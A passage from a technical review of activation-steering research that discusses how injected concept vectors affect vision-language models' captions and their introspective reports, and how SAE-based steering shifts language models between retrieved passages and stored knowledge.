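Deng and colleagues saw the collapse at α = 5 only in the last layers, where the boost exceeded 10²⁵, or about 58 logits. Success stayed high in the intermediate layers.

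Another of the paper's measures, which uses a separate text-embedding model to compare the meaning of the whole description with that of the concept, kept rising at α = 5. Text that just repeats "fish" could score well on this measure, but the judge would reject it as nonsense. High similarity with a low success rate therefore suggests that the descriptions mention the concept heavily but are ungrammatical. When a vector is added at an intermediate layer, later layers can still adjust its effect, whereas a vector added at the end of the model acts almost directly on the choice of every word.

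Removal has similar limits. Bhattacharjee tested a text-derived direction that earlier researchers had used to reduce hallucination, and doubling its strength cut the preserved caption content from 41% to 5%. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) instead trains a vision encoder whose features are easier to interpret. It reports that suppressing a concept's features removes that concept from the output, and that boosting a new concept's features works but risks corrupting the model.

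### Subtracting a visible object

To remove an object that the picture does show, Deng and colleagues subtracted its vector:

h ← h − αv

The models then mentioned the object much less often, especially when the researchers subtracted the vector in deeper layers. But the logit boost for the object's word rose to between 10⁶ and 10⁸, an increase of about 14 to 18 logits.

The two results are compatible if other logits rose more. For example, if "apple" starts with a logit of 14 and "bowl" with 12, "apple" is about seven times as likely as "bowl". If subtraction raises "apple" to 30 and "bowl" to 34, "apple" is boosted by a factor of e¹⁶, or nearly 9 million, but "bowl" is now about 55 times as likely as "apple". Deng and colleagues do not report the probability or rank of the object's word, or the boosts of unrelated words, so their figures cannot show whether the model still tended to name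 the object.

They interpret the rise as compensation. In their account, the vision encoder keeps supplying evidence through cross-attention, and the model focuses on the picture to recover the concept missing from the residual stream. Cross-attention layers let text positions read image vectors that stay outside the text sequence. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this design with that of models such as Qwen2.5-VL, which insert image tokens into the sequence.

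The other models in the experiment also insert image tokens. Qwen (2025) describes the same basic design for Qwen3-VL, which also feeds visual features into the first three layers of the language model only. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes a projector that maps image features into the text space, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes Gemma 3's image tokens as placed directly in the prompt. The explanation is therefore wrong about how these models receive pictures.

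A modified version might still be right, since later positions can attend to the image tokens again through ordinary self-attention. Researchers could test this by measuring how much attention the image tokens receive before and after the subtraction, and by blocking that attention to see whether the logit still rises. Deng and colleagues did neither, and acknowledge that they inferred the compensation from the effects of steering.

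The fall in mentions is also weaker evidence than it looks for Deng and colleagues' claim that the model needs the subtracted representation to name the object, because an intervention can remove an object from a description by damaging the description generally. When Bhattacharjee removed an object's direction from the tokens covering it, the object disappeared from 39.3% of captions. Removing a random direction of the same size had this effect in only 0.7% of captions, so the effect was specific to the object's direction. Removing the average direction of all image tokens removed the object from 86.0% of captions, but preserved only 14.1% of their other content.

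An edit that fails to insert a new object can still remove the original one. When Bhattacharjee filled an object's place with copies of another object's average activation, the new object appeared in 6.7% of captions and the old one vanished from 44.0%. Removal is easier because the edit only has to make the object's tokens unrecognisable, while insertion has to produce tokens that the model recognises as something else.

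## Whether the model reports an injected concept as seen or as thought

Steering can make a model mention a fish when it describes a picture of a fruit bowl, but the description doesn't show whether the model had any sign that the fish came from outside the picture. To find out, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues told each model that a researcher might have injected a "thought" into its activations, showed it an image, and asked what it saw and what the thought was.

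Psychologists call the corresponding ability in people reality monitoring. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye set out the theory in 1981, and Johnson's later column *Reality Monitoring* describes the ability as the processes by which people tell real events from imagined ones. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) explains that, on this theory, memories carry no label stating their source, so people infer it from a memory's features. Perceived events tend to leave more sensory detail, while imagined events tend to leave more trace of the mental work that produced them.

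The inference can go wrong in either direction. Garrison and colleagues gave 45 adults word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", sometimes leaving out the second word so that participants had to supply it. When participants later mistook a word's source, they more often took an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse.

A VLM does not label its internal information by source. An injected vector is added to the same residual stream that carries information from the image, so later layers can distinguish the two only if their representations differ. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) tested a related ability in 11 VLMs, that of tracking whether information came from the image or the text. Both of these are part of the input, whereas an injected concept is in neither.

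### Three answers on every trial

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tell the model in the prompt that the researcher injects thoughts on only some trials, and that "an injected thought is separate from the image you are shown". The model must fill in three lines. SEEN takes one word for the main object in the image, INJECTED takes yes or no, and THOUGHT takes one word for the injected thought. If the image shows a laptop and the researchers have injected "airplane", the correct answers are laptop, yes and airplane.

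The 150 concepts are all things one can picture, such as an apple, a volcano or a hedgehog, and the researchers generated an image of each. With no injection, Gemma-3-27B named 147 of the 150 correctly and the five other VLMs each named between 130 and 144, so failure to recognize the images explains few of the errors that follow.

For most trials, the researchers built the steering vector from text. They took the activation at the end of a request such as "Tell me about dogs" and subtracted the average activation for 50 unrelated words. They added this vector only at the answer positions, so the concept was never present in the image tokens or the question.

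In a correct thought report, which the researchers call clean introspection, the model answers yes to INJECTED and names the concept on the THOUGHT line but not on the SEEN line. The researchers counted a word as naming the concept if a small text-embedding model placed it closer to that concept than to any of the other 149. This test is lenient and accepts "loyalty" for "dog". One of the researchers labelled 307 answers by hand without knowing the automatic scores, and agreed with only 64% of the embedding model's matches. The same researcher agreed with 99% of exact-word matches, but exact matching missed some plurals and synonyms. The researchers therefore report both scores for their main results.

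### Gemma-3-27B in front of a grey image

With a plain grey image and the vector added at layer 37 of 62 at α = 0.2, Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 44.7% of trials and gave a correct thought report in 34.7%. It reported an injection in three of 972 trials without one (0.3%), and never did so when the added vector was a random one of the same length. On the 100 concepts not used to choose the layer and strength, it gave a correct thought report in 33.0% of trials.

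A steered model might write "dog" in the THOUGHT line simply because steering makes "dog" a likely word. To check, the researchers made the same injections but asked only for the main object and for "the first single word that comes to your mind". The exact concept word then appeared in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when the prompt asked about thoughts. Under the lenient scoring, the gap was smaller, at 15.3% compared with 34.7%.

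This control has two weaknesses. The researchers picked the layer and strength that gave the most correct thought reports, and other settings might have favoured the free word. It may also be harder to steer the model's answer when it can give any word than when the line calls for the name of a concept. Asking the model to guess a hidden word would have been a closer comparison. The researchers did rule out a general push towards agreement, since the injections never turned a correct no into a yes on 100 unrelated factual questions.

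In another 22.7% of trials, the model wrote the injected concept in the SEEN line, although the image was entirely grey. By definition, none of these trials count as correct thought reports, so the model named the concept in at least 57% of all trials and gave the wrong source in about two-fifths of those.

Stronger steering made this error more common. The model reported the concept as seen in 0% of trials at α = 0.1, 22.7% at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4. At 0.4, some answers no longer followed the required format. The study counts these as failures, so the share among correctly formatted answers may be higher than 51%.

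People show something similar. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, asked participants to imagine a striped pattern while they watched visual noise. On the last trial, without warning, a faint real pattern appeared in the noise. Of the participants who imagined stripes running the same way as the real ones, 41% judged that they had seen something real, compared with 25% of those who imagined stripes at right angles to the real ones. Among participants whose imagined stripes matched, those who judged the pattern real also reported more vivid imagery. Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that the brain mixes imagined and perceived signals and treats the mixture as real once it is strong enough.

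Nobody has tested for such a threshold in a VLM, and one result from Gemma-3-27B suggests that strength isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers started adding the vector about 60 tokens earlier, before the instructions on how to answer, the share of trials in which the model reported the concept as seen fell from 22.7% to 6.0%. Correct reports of the concept as a thought fell much less, to 28.0%. If the total amount of injected signal determined which kind of report the model gave, adding the vector at more positions should have produced more reports of seeing the concept.

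### Five other models

The researchers tuned the layer and strength separately for each model. The first two columns use exact-word scoring, and the last two use the lenient scoring.

| Model | Named as a thought | Named when only steered | Reported as seen | Correct thought report, grey image | Correct thought report, other object in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.3% | 3.3% | 22.7% | 34.7% | 2.7% |
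| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 6.0% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 21.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.3% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5.3% | – | 48.7% | 6.7% | 16.0% |

Only Gemma-3-27B named the injected concept more often when asked about thoughts than under steering alone. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not follow the format of the steering-only prompt, so it has no baseline.

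Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B fail in different ways. Qwen3.5-4B wrote the injected concept as the word it was free to choose in 21.3% of trials, so the vector clearly worked, but it reported an injection in only 2.7%. Qwen3-VL-8B reported an injection in 61.3% of trials with a concept vector, 9.3% with a random vector and none without an injection. It evidently responded to something about concept vectors that random vectors lack, but it could rarely name the concept.

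The more detailed experiments on depth, entry point and mechanism used only Gemma-3-27B, and the study doesn't establish why this model differs. Size is one possible reason, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has more total parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

### When the image shows something else

The grey image contains no object, whereas the image in the conflict trials showed one unrelated to the injected concept. Gemma-3-27B usually still named the visible object correctly, but it reported an injection in 15.3% of trials, compared with 44.7% with the grey image, and its correct thought reports fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. Real photographs had the same effect. For the 36 concepts that the researchers could match to photographs, correct thought reports fell from 41.7% with the grey image to 1.9%.

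The drop depends on the injection layer. With the vector at layer 33, the model gave correct thought reports in 8.0% of trials with the grey image and 8.7% with an unrelated object, so the object did not lower the rate. The laptop and airplane answers come from this layer. With the grey image, injection at layer 37 works much better than at layer 33, but showing an unrelated object removes nearly all of that advantage.

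The drop also depends on the prompt. A paraphrase that introduces the task as "an experiment on self-monitoring" made Gemma-3-27B report an injection for 93% of concept images when nothing had been injected. The thoughts it gave were associations with the visible object, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. This is the reverse source error, in which the model attributes something it derived from the picture to an injection. InternVL3.5-8B did the same on 150 of 151 images under the standard prompt.

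Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues rightly say that a yes under this paraphrase does not count as detection. But a tendency to say yes cannot explain how the model correctly names an unrelated concept. In the conflict trials at layer 37, the model correctly named both the visible object and the injected concept 21.3% of the time under the paraphrase, compared with 2.7% under the standard prompt. So the injected concept was probably still available in many of the trials where the model did not report it under the standard prompt. In those trials, the visible object seems to have made the model less likely to report an injection, without erasing the concept.

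When the injected concept matched the image, for example "dog" injected while the model was given a picture of a dog, the model reported seeing it in 87% to 99% of trials. At layer 37, it also reported the concept as a thought in only about 1% of trials.

LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the opposite pattern. It reported the concept as seen in nearly half of the trials with a grey image, and its correct thought reports rose from 6.7% to 16.0% when an unrelated object was in view. InternVL3.5-8B's correct thought reports rose more, to 44%, at one of its later layers. The answer format could explain these results even if the models have no awareness of where the concept came from. With a grey image, the model can put the injected concept on the SEEN line, but a visible object takes up that line, so the concept goes on the THOUGHT line. LLaVA's other answers support this sceptical reading, since it reported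 an injection in 21.3% of trials with random vectors, compared with 30.0% with concept vectors, and for 28 of 151 images with no injection.

In a further test, the evidence in the image had far more influence than the injected concept. The researchers wrote Gemma-3-27B's answer for it, naming either the object in the image or an unrelated one, and asked whether the model had intended that answer. It accepted the right name in 97% of trials and rejected the wrong one in 99%. When the researchers injected the wrong concept beforehand, which might have made the wrong answer seem intended, the model accepted that answer in at most 1.3% of trials. The model could have given all these answers by checking the name against the image.

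### One sentence in the prompt

Small changes to the prompt moved the concept from one line of the answer to another, with the same vectors and layer and a grey image.

| Prompt | Correct thought report | Reported as seen |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| Adds that most trials have no injection | 20.7% | 24.7% |
| Omits the sentence that separates thoughts from the image | 10.0% | 65% |
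| Asks for INJECTED before SEEN | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Uses an introduction adapted from text-only experiments | 0.0% | 52.0% |

Without the separating sentence, the concept came up more often than before, in at least 75% of trials. The main change was in the source the model gave for it. If Gemma-3-27B had a reliable internal signal of where a concept came from, removing one sentence should not have had this effect.

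Asking for INJECTED first, by contrast, largely removed the concept from the answer. Correct thought reports stayed at 0.7% even when the researchers made the model write 2, 6 or 11 tokens before it had to say yes or no, which suggests that the concept didn't disappear because the model had written too few tokens under the influence of the vector.

They then tried to recover the missing reports with a second vector. For half of the concepts, they recorded the activation at layer 45 just before the model answered yes or no. All of these trials contained an injection, but the model leaned towards yes in some and no in others. Subtracting the average activation in the "no" trials from the average in the "yes" trials gave a direction that moves the model from no to yes. They added this direction, alongside the concept vector, on trials with the other half.

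Under the INJECTED-first prompt, adding the second vector raised reports of an injection from none to 80% and correct thought reports to 38.7%, slightly above the best result without it. The second vector cannot have supplied the concepts. When the researchers added it under the standard prompt with no concept injected, the model reported an injection for 83% of neutral images and made up thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness". The INJECTED-first prompt produced one such false report in 12 images, too few to rule out a much higher rate.

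The same direction rarely produced correct thought reports with the introduction adapted from text-only experiments. The model said yes in 39% of trials, but correctly reported the concept as a thought in just 2.7% and still listed it as seen in 49%. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues therefore distinguish a closed "report gate", where the model leaves out a concept that it could name, from source misattribution, where it names the concept as something visible. Pushing the model towards yes helps only with the closed gate. They do not claim to have found a separate circuit for each failure.

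### Injecting into the image instead of the answer

The experiments so far added the vector at the tokens the model generates. The researchers also added vectors to the image tokens and inside the vision encoder, again with a grey image. In these tests they used visual vectors, built from the activations that images of each concept produce.

| Where the vector enters | Vector | α | Reported as seen | Injection reported |
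|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, layer 26 | Visual | 1.0 | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| Projector output | Visual | 0.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Image tokens, layer 5 | Visual | 0.4 | 62.0% | 0.0% |
| Image tokens, layer 21 | Visual | 0.2 | 46.7% | 0.0% |
| Image tokens, layer 21 | Random | 0.8 | 0.0% | 46.0% |
| Answer positions, layer 37 | Text | 0.2 | 22.7% | 44.7% |

Injecting visual vectors into the image tokens at layer 21 led the model to report the concept as seen in 47% to 49% of trials and to report an injection in 0% to 2%. Reports of seeing the concept count as source errors in this task because the researchers injected it. But the model may be reading what the altered tokens encode, as with the red rose whose image tokens researchers had switched to blue.

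The model can detect some disturbances in the image tokens. Random vectors led it to report an injection in up to 46% of trials, although they gave it no concept to name. The random vector in the table is four times as strong as the visual one in the row above, so comparing the two rows does not isolate the effect of content. Still, a vector that resembles the normal encoding of a dog gives the model little sign of an injection, unlike a random vector, which resembles nothing in particular. People who judge a memory by its features would likewise mistake an imagined event for a real one if it came with enough sensory detail.

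The remaining rows differ in layer, strength and vector type as well as position, so position alone may not explain the contrast between image tokens and answer positions. Visual vectors also produced some correct thought reports when added at the answer positions. The rate was 6.7% at layer 29, about the same as for text vectors, and 4.7% at layer 37, compared with 34.7% for text vectors.

The null result at the projector output is odd, because swapping colours in the image tokens works at that point in other VLMs, including a smaller Gemma 3. The steering strengths may have been too low, since the researchers tried nothing above 0.4 there, or a vector averaged over a whole image may work better at later layers.

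Text vectors did no better than random vectors when injected at the image tokens. At high strength, both kinds led Gemma-3-27B to report an injection in about half of the trials, and the model often named a stock object and a matching thought, such as a cat and "curiosity".

Text vectors still carry some visual information, even in the first layer. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, took text vectors from a smaller Gemma 3 model and adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its encoding pointed the same way. With vectors from layer 1, a separate model given only the category recognised the intended animal in more than half of the images. In Gemma-3-27B, though, the text vector closest to a visual vector belonged to the same concept only 4% of the time at layer 13, rising to 67% at layer 53. In the layers where changes to the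 image tokens still affect the answer, a text vector is apparently too poor a match to make the model report seeing the object.

### Replacing the picture partway through

To find out at which layers a visible object suppresses thought reports, the researchers let Gemma-3-27B process a picture up to a chosen layer, then replaced all 256 image tokens with those of the grey image from that layer on. Text positions could therefore attend to the real picture only in the earlier layers, but they kept any information they had already taken from it.

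When the replacement of the picture began at layer 5 or layer 15, correct thought reports returned to 32.7% and 33.3%, close to the 34.7% for a grey image. When it began at layer 25 or later, they stayed between 0.7% and 2.7%. The information that suppresses thought reports must therefore pass from the image tokens to the text positions between layers 15 and 25.

With the late replacements, the model reported the injected concept as the visible object in 69% to 77% of trials, far more often than when the image was grey from the start. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggest that the early layers establish that there is something to see, and that the injected concept then determines what it is. This is still a guess, because they did not look for a separate representation of "something is there", but it fits both parts of the result.

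Replacing the image tokens also shows that the model still needs the picture after layer 25. Even a replacement at layer 41 made the model name the injected concept instead of the visible object, which it usually named. If the text positions had already read everything they used from the image, the replacement would have changed nothing. The study's claim that text positions no longer read the image after layer 25 is therefore too strong. The suppression comes from layers 15 to 25, but the object's name seems to reach the text positions later.

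Work on other models supports this division, showing that different facts about an image can reach the answer by different routes and at different depths. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, transplanted activations between runs with the same question and different images. When they asked Qwen3-VL-4B an open question about which object an image showed, the answer depended on the image tokens, and information passed directly from them to the last position in the later layers. For questions about the relation between two objects, the information moved into the question's own tokens in the middle layers, and the answer depended on those tokens.

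### Captions against yes-or-no answers

Injected concepts can also affect the model's answers when the prompt doesn't mention thoughts. In the caption tests, visual vectors at layer 21 can put an absent object into 87% of Gemma-3-27B's plain captions. In one example, the model described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. Visual vectors in the image tokens and strong text vectors at the answer positions affected captions most, and the model also tended to report these injections as seen in the three-line task.

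The injections had far less effect on direct questions about the absent object. Yes answers rose from 7% to at most 19%, about as much as with random vectors. When asked about the object that was there, the model said yes for 96% of photographs. The 7% may include some correct answers, because the researchers used the photographs' labels to decide what was absent, and labels can miss objects.

The study does not test any explanation for this gap. The simplest explanation applies to vectors at the answer positions. A vector for "dog" makes the word "dog" more likely, so the model can write it in a caption, but the vector doesn't favour "yes" over "no" when the model answers a direct question. This cannot fully explain the gap for vectors in the image tokens, because a model that finds a dog encoded there should answer "yes".

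In that case, the difference may lie in the route that image information takes to the answer. Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Intervene-All-Paths*, stopped the answer positions of LLaVA-1.5-7B from reading the image tokens. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects fell by only one or two percentage points, evidently because the question's tokens had already collected what the model needed. Captions suffered more: the share mentioning at least one object not in the image rose from 52.2% to 62.4%. Salazar and colleagues likewise found that limiting the model to a fixed set of answers shifted object recognition towards the route through the question. However, they warn that blocking one route can push a model onto another that it would not normally use. Qian and colleagues' result therefore shows that LLaVA can answer these questions without direct access to the image, but it may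 not usually do so.

If Gemma-3-27B works in the same way, the question's tokens may take in information from the image tokens before layer 21, when the image tokens are still unaltered. A vector added at layer 21 would then come too late to change the yes-or-no answer but early enough to change the caption. Bhattacharjee's experiment with giraffes fits this idea, because the edit came before the language model had processed the image and changed most of the yes-or-no answers. Repeating the yes-or-no questions with vectors added at layer 5 would test this directly.

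Captions may also be less reliable than direct answers even without steering. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 images in detail, then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was there. It said that about 10% of the objects were not. Object-detection software tended to match the later answer. Sun and colleagues conclude that some of these errors come from the model's expectations about text and not from misreading the image. They attribute LLaVA's better direct answers to its training on questions in that format. Steering could cause the same kind of error in captions by making an object's name a more likely continuation of the text. However, Gemma-3-27B's captions were single sentences, so they had much less preceding text to lead the model into such errors than the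 long descriptions that Sun and colleagues studied.

It is an open question whether hallucinations without steering arise from internally activated concepts, as these injections suggest. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that an instruction alone can activate a concept while the model processes a picture of something else. They told Gemma-3-27B either to imagine an object other than the one in the picture or not to think about that other object, then had it write the fixed sentence "This is a photo of a" followed by the name of the visible object. Across the later layers, the activations pointed further towards the other object under "imagine" than under "do not think" for 95% to 99% of concepts. Because the researchers had fixed the sentence, the test could not show whether the model would have mentioned the imagined object in a caption of its own.

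## Steering how far a model trusts a retrieved passage or an image

Many systems look up documents and put them in the prompt before a language model answers. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when a retrieved passage contradicts the knowledge stored in the model's weights. Steering can change which source the answer comes from, as it did with a single direction that Minder and colleagues found.

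### One question with two answers

One example test question in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) is who won the 1994 NCAA championship, the American college basketball title. The Arkansas Razorbacks did, but the passage in the prompt names the Duke Blue Devils. A model answers "Duke" if it follows the passage and "Arkansas" if it relies on parametric knowledge.

If a vector controls which source the model relies on, it should also produce "Kansas" when the passage names Kansas, and it should work just as well on a question about a novelist.

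The question comes from NQSwap, a dataset that pairs real questions with passages in which another name replaces the correct answer. Macnoise, also used in these experiments, contains passages with false answers too. On both datasets, a model that follows the passage gets the question wrong. In these studies, a "faithful" answer is one that matches the passage, even if it is false.

### How SpARE finds and edits the latents

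Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, developed SpARE, a method that can push a model toward either the passage or what it learned in training. They first trained simple classifiers to detect conflicts between the two, using the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The classifiers did best in the middle layers, and their results show that information about the conflict is present before the model writes its first word.

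To build the edit, the researchers sorted questions with conflicting passages by whether the model had answered from the passage or from memory. They recorded the residual stream at the last position of each prompt, split it into latents with an SAE, and averaged each latent within each group.

Most latents have nothing to do with whether the model answers from the passage or from memory. To find the ones that do, the researchers computed the mutual information between each latent's activation and the source of the answer, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the source. They kept only the highest-scoring latents, which in Gemma-2-9B made up less than 0.05% of all latents in the six layers they edited. They labeled each of these a passage latent if it was more active when the model followed the passage, and a memory latent otherwise.

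To steer toward memory, SpARE lowers the passage latents and raises the memory latents. The amounts depend on how active each latent already is. Suppose a passage latent averages 4 when the model follows the passage. If its current value is 6, SpARE subtracts 4, but if its current value is 3, SpARE subtracts only 3, because a latent cannot go below zero. If a memory latent averages 5 and is now at 2, SpARE adds 3. If it is already at 7, SpARE adds nothing. SpARE then multiplies each amount by the latent's direction and changes the residual stream:

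h ← h + α(memory directions to add − passage directions to remove)

Steering toward the passage swaps the two roles. The method adds the change to the original stream instead of replacing the stream with the SAE's reconstruction, because the reconstruction loses information and using it brought accuracy close to zero.

SpARE edits only the last position of the prompt. It leaves the positions that hold the passage unchanged, so "Duke" is still available to later layers. The steering therefore truly conflicts with the evidence, unlike the colour swap, which changed the rose in every image token.

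The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the target source, before and after steering toward that source.

| Dataset | Model | Answers from memory | Answers from the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQSwap | Llama-3-8B | 26.6% → 47.5% | 42.7% → 77.7% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 22.2% → 43.8% | 41.7% → 69.3% |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 26.3% → 44.1% | 46.0% → 73.8% |
| Macnoise | Llama-3-8B | 19.0% → 30.7% | 69.4% → 92.2% |
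| | Llama-2-7B | 22.4% → 35.4% | 62.4% → 87.3% |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 17.1% → 35.5% | 59.3% → 88.0% |

For comparison, a method that adds an ordinary steering vector reached 37.9% for memory and 51.9% for the passage with Llama-3-8B on NQSwap.

Some of the gain comes from questions where the unsteered answer matched neither source. Without steering, Llama-3-8B gave one of the two expected answers to about 69% of NQSwap questions. Steering toward the passage produced the passage's answer for 77.7%, so such questions must account for at least 8 percentage points. Some of their unsteered answers may have been right but worded differently, which exact matching counts as wrong.

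### Answering against the passage

When SpARE steered Llama-3-8B toward its memory, the model gave the remembered answer instead of the passage's answer to nearly half of the NQSwap questions, up from about a quarter. The false answer was still in the prompt, and the edit contained no information about the true one.

Steering toward memory gained 12 to 22 percentage points, compared with 23 to 35 for steering toward the passage. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' general preference for what is in the prompt. But answering from memory is harder, because the model has to know the answer, whereas the passage always supplies one to copy. When Goyal and Daumé asked Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, NQSwap questions without a passage, it gave the original answer 49% of the time. If Llama-3-8B knows a similar share of the answers, 47.5% is close to the most that steering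 toward memory could achieve, and the smaller gain for memory mostly reflects gaps in the model's knowledge.

Removing the passage's influence was not enough to make the model give the answer it remembered. When Zhao and colleagues only lowered the latents for the unwanted source, whether that was the passage or the model's memory, accuracy fell to zero. They take this as a sign that SpARE removes the original behaviour effectively, but an edit that damaged the model's ability to answer would also score zero. When they only raised the latents for the wanted source, accuracy was lower than with no steering.

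Steering toward memory with SpARE also made the conflict harder to detect. The classifier used to detect conflicts became less accurate right after the edited layer, because the activations had moved closer to those from runs where the passage agrees with memory. Steering toward the passage made the conflict easier to detect.

### Key paths

In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed that many of the latents SpARE selects contribute little. They raised one latent at a time in layers 30 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, and some single latents changed more answers than SpARE did with all the latents it selected in that layer. Mutual information did not reliably identify these latents, since a latent can correlate with following the passage just because a more important latent activates it.

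The researchers look for latents that rise when many others are raised. In each of a range of layers, they take the ten passage latents with the highest mutual information. They raise each one alone and record which five latents rise most in its own layer and in each later one. Each effect becomes an arrow in a graph, and the latents with the most incoming arrows become candidates. The researchers then test candidates individually to find the layer where steering works best, and steer the best-connected latents in that layer and the layers before it. Depending on the model and dataset, they steer 8 to 15 latents, from dictionaries of about 131,000 per layer.

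The method only adds directions and steers only toward the passage. Zhao and colleagues had found that adding alone made things worse, so whether removal is necessary evidently depends on which latents researchers choose and how strongly they raise them.

Zhang and colleagues tested only questions that the unsteered model had answered from memory instead of from the passage. The unsteered models therefore scored between 0% and 2.7% when the researchers ran them again.

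| Dataset | Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQSwap | SpARE | 68.8% | 48.8% | 69.5% |
| | Key paths | 72.8% | 50.7% | 79.3% |
| Macnoise | SpARE | 55.7% | 54.3% | 43.0% |
| | Key paths | 63.8% | 58.5% | 75.8% |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18%. The absolute gain is about 10 percentage points, and more than half of it comes from Gemma-2-9B on Macnoise, where the researchers think SpARE steers the wrong layers. The other five comparisons gain less than 6 points on average.

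The clearer improvement is in side effects. When the passage and the model's memory agreed, the unsteered models answered at least 99% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to between 77% and 95% with SpARE, but stayed between 95% and 99% with key paths. Since both sources gave the same answer, switching from one to the other could not have caused the drop, so steering must have damaged the models' answers in some other way.

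SpARE also transferred badly to FaithEval in two Llama models. The passages in this dataset support false answers with more than a swapped name. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's answer 48.0% of the time. SpARE lowered this to 11.1%, even though its settings, taken from Macnoise, were meant to make the model follow passages more. Key paths raised it to 60.2%. In Llama-3-8B, SpARE lowered the rate from 51.7% to 20.0%, while key paths raised it to 61.2%. In Gemma-2-9B, both methods raised it from 52.0% to about 61% with their Macnoise settings. The scores do not show whether the steered Llama models fell back on memory or gave answers that matched neither source.

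Both methods normally edit only the last position of the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues applied SpARE at every position during a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the models began to write fragments of web addresses and scored 23% to 30%, about the same as guessing. They scored 60% to 67% with key paths and 64% to 70% without steering.

Attention measurements suggest how a steering vector can change the answer without encoding a rival fact. When the researchers increased the activation of a key latent in Gemma-2-9B, most of the attention heads they examined in a later layer gave more weight to the answer words in the passage. If the passage names Duke, the last token position attends more strongly to "Duke", and the same edit would strengthen another team if the passage named that team instead.

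### When the passage does not answer the question

Following the passage helps only if the passage is relevant. Goyal and Daumé tested this with a third version of the basketball example, in which the passage says the Kentucky Wildcats won the championship in 1996. This passage is on the right topic but does not contradict the model's knowledge about 1994, so the answer should remain "Arkansas".

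They steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using five methods. They built each vector from 256 training questions. Four of the methods mainly contrasted a swapped passage followed by its own answer with the same passage followed by the original answer. To protect the models' own knowledge, they added examples that had the original answer but no passage. The table shows the results for difference-of-means vectors.

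| Model | Swapped passage: gives its answer | No passage: gives original answer | Irrelevant passage: gives original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

Judging by the first two columns alone, steering appears to make models follow passages with little harm. Most methods also left general knowledge, arithmetic and fluency largely intact, but a vector trained directly to produce the desired answers cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on a general-knowledge exam from 55% to 28%.

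Steering reduced accuracy much more when the passages were irrelevant, by 10 to 25 percentage points across all models and methods. In the three models other than Llama-3.1-8B, difference-of-means steering left few correct answers. Irrelevant passages had already lowered accuracy in the unsteered models.

The training examples probably explain why these vectors did well on swapped passages and badly on irrelevant ones. Every passage in the examples contained an answer to the question, so the data fit both "use the passage if it answers the question" and "answer with a name in the passage". The examples without a passage did not distinguish the two rules either. A vector for the second rule would produce the same pattern of results. However, the score counts only how often the original answer appeared, so it does not show how many of the wrong answers were names like "Kentucky".

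Adding irrelevant passages to the training set might fix this failure, but the vector could still fail on other kinds of passages missing from the set, such as those that give two candidate answers.

### When the picture disagrees with memory or text

A picture can also conflict with what a model expects to see. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies three VLMs that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. One picture shows a surreal arrangement of fruit, including blue apples. When asked whether there were any blue apples, a model listed blue among the colours of the fruit, but then stated that the apples were red. It concluded that the only blue fruit was a bell pepper, which it also described as "yellow and orange, not blue".

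The word "blue" in the model's reasoning suggests that it had information about the colour, but it did not assign that colour to the apples. There was a similar gap between what a model retained and what it answered when the pictures showed animals with the wrong number of legs.

Tang and colleagues built datasets for three conflicts: image against memory, image against text, and memory against text. Their steering vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on words where it followed the reliable source and on words where it followed the other. They scaled the vector to length 1 and added it in one layer. They also tried two methods that change word choice directly. Contrastive decoding compares the model's word scores when it is given the real image with its scores when it is given a blank one, then amplifies the difference. Probe-guided decoding takes the five most likely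 next words and favours those that a conflict-detecting probe scores as free of conflict.

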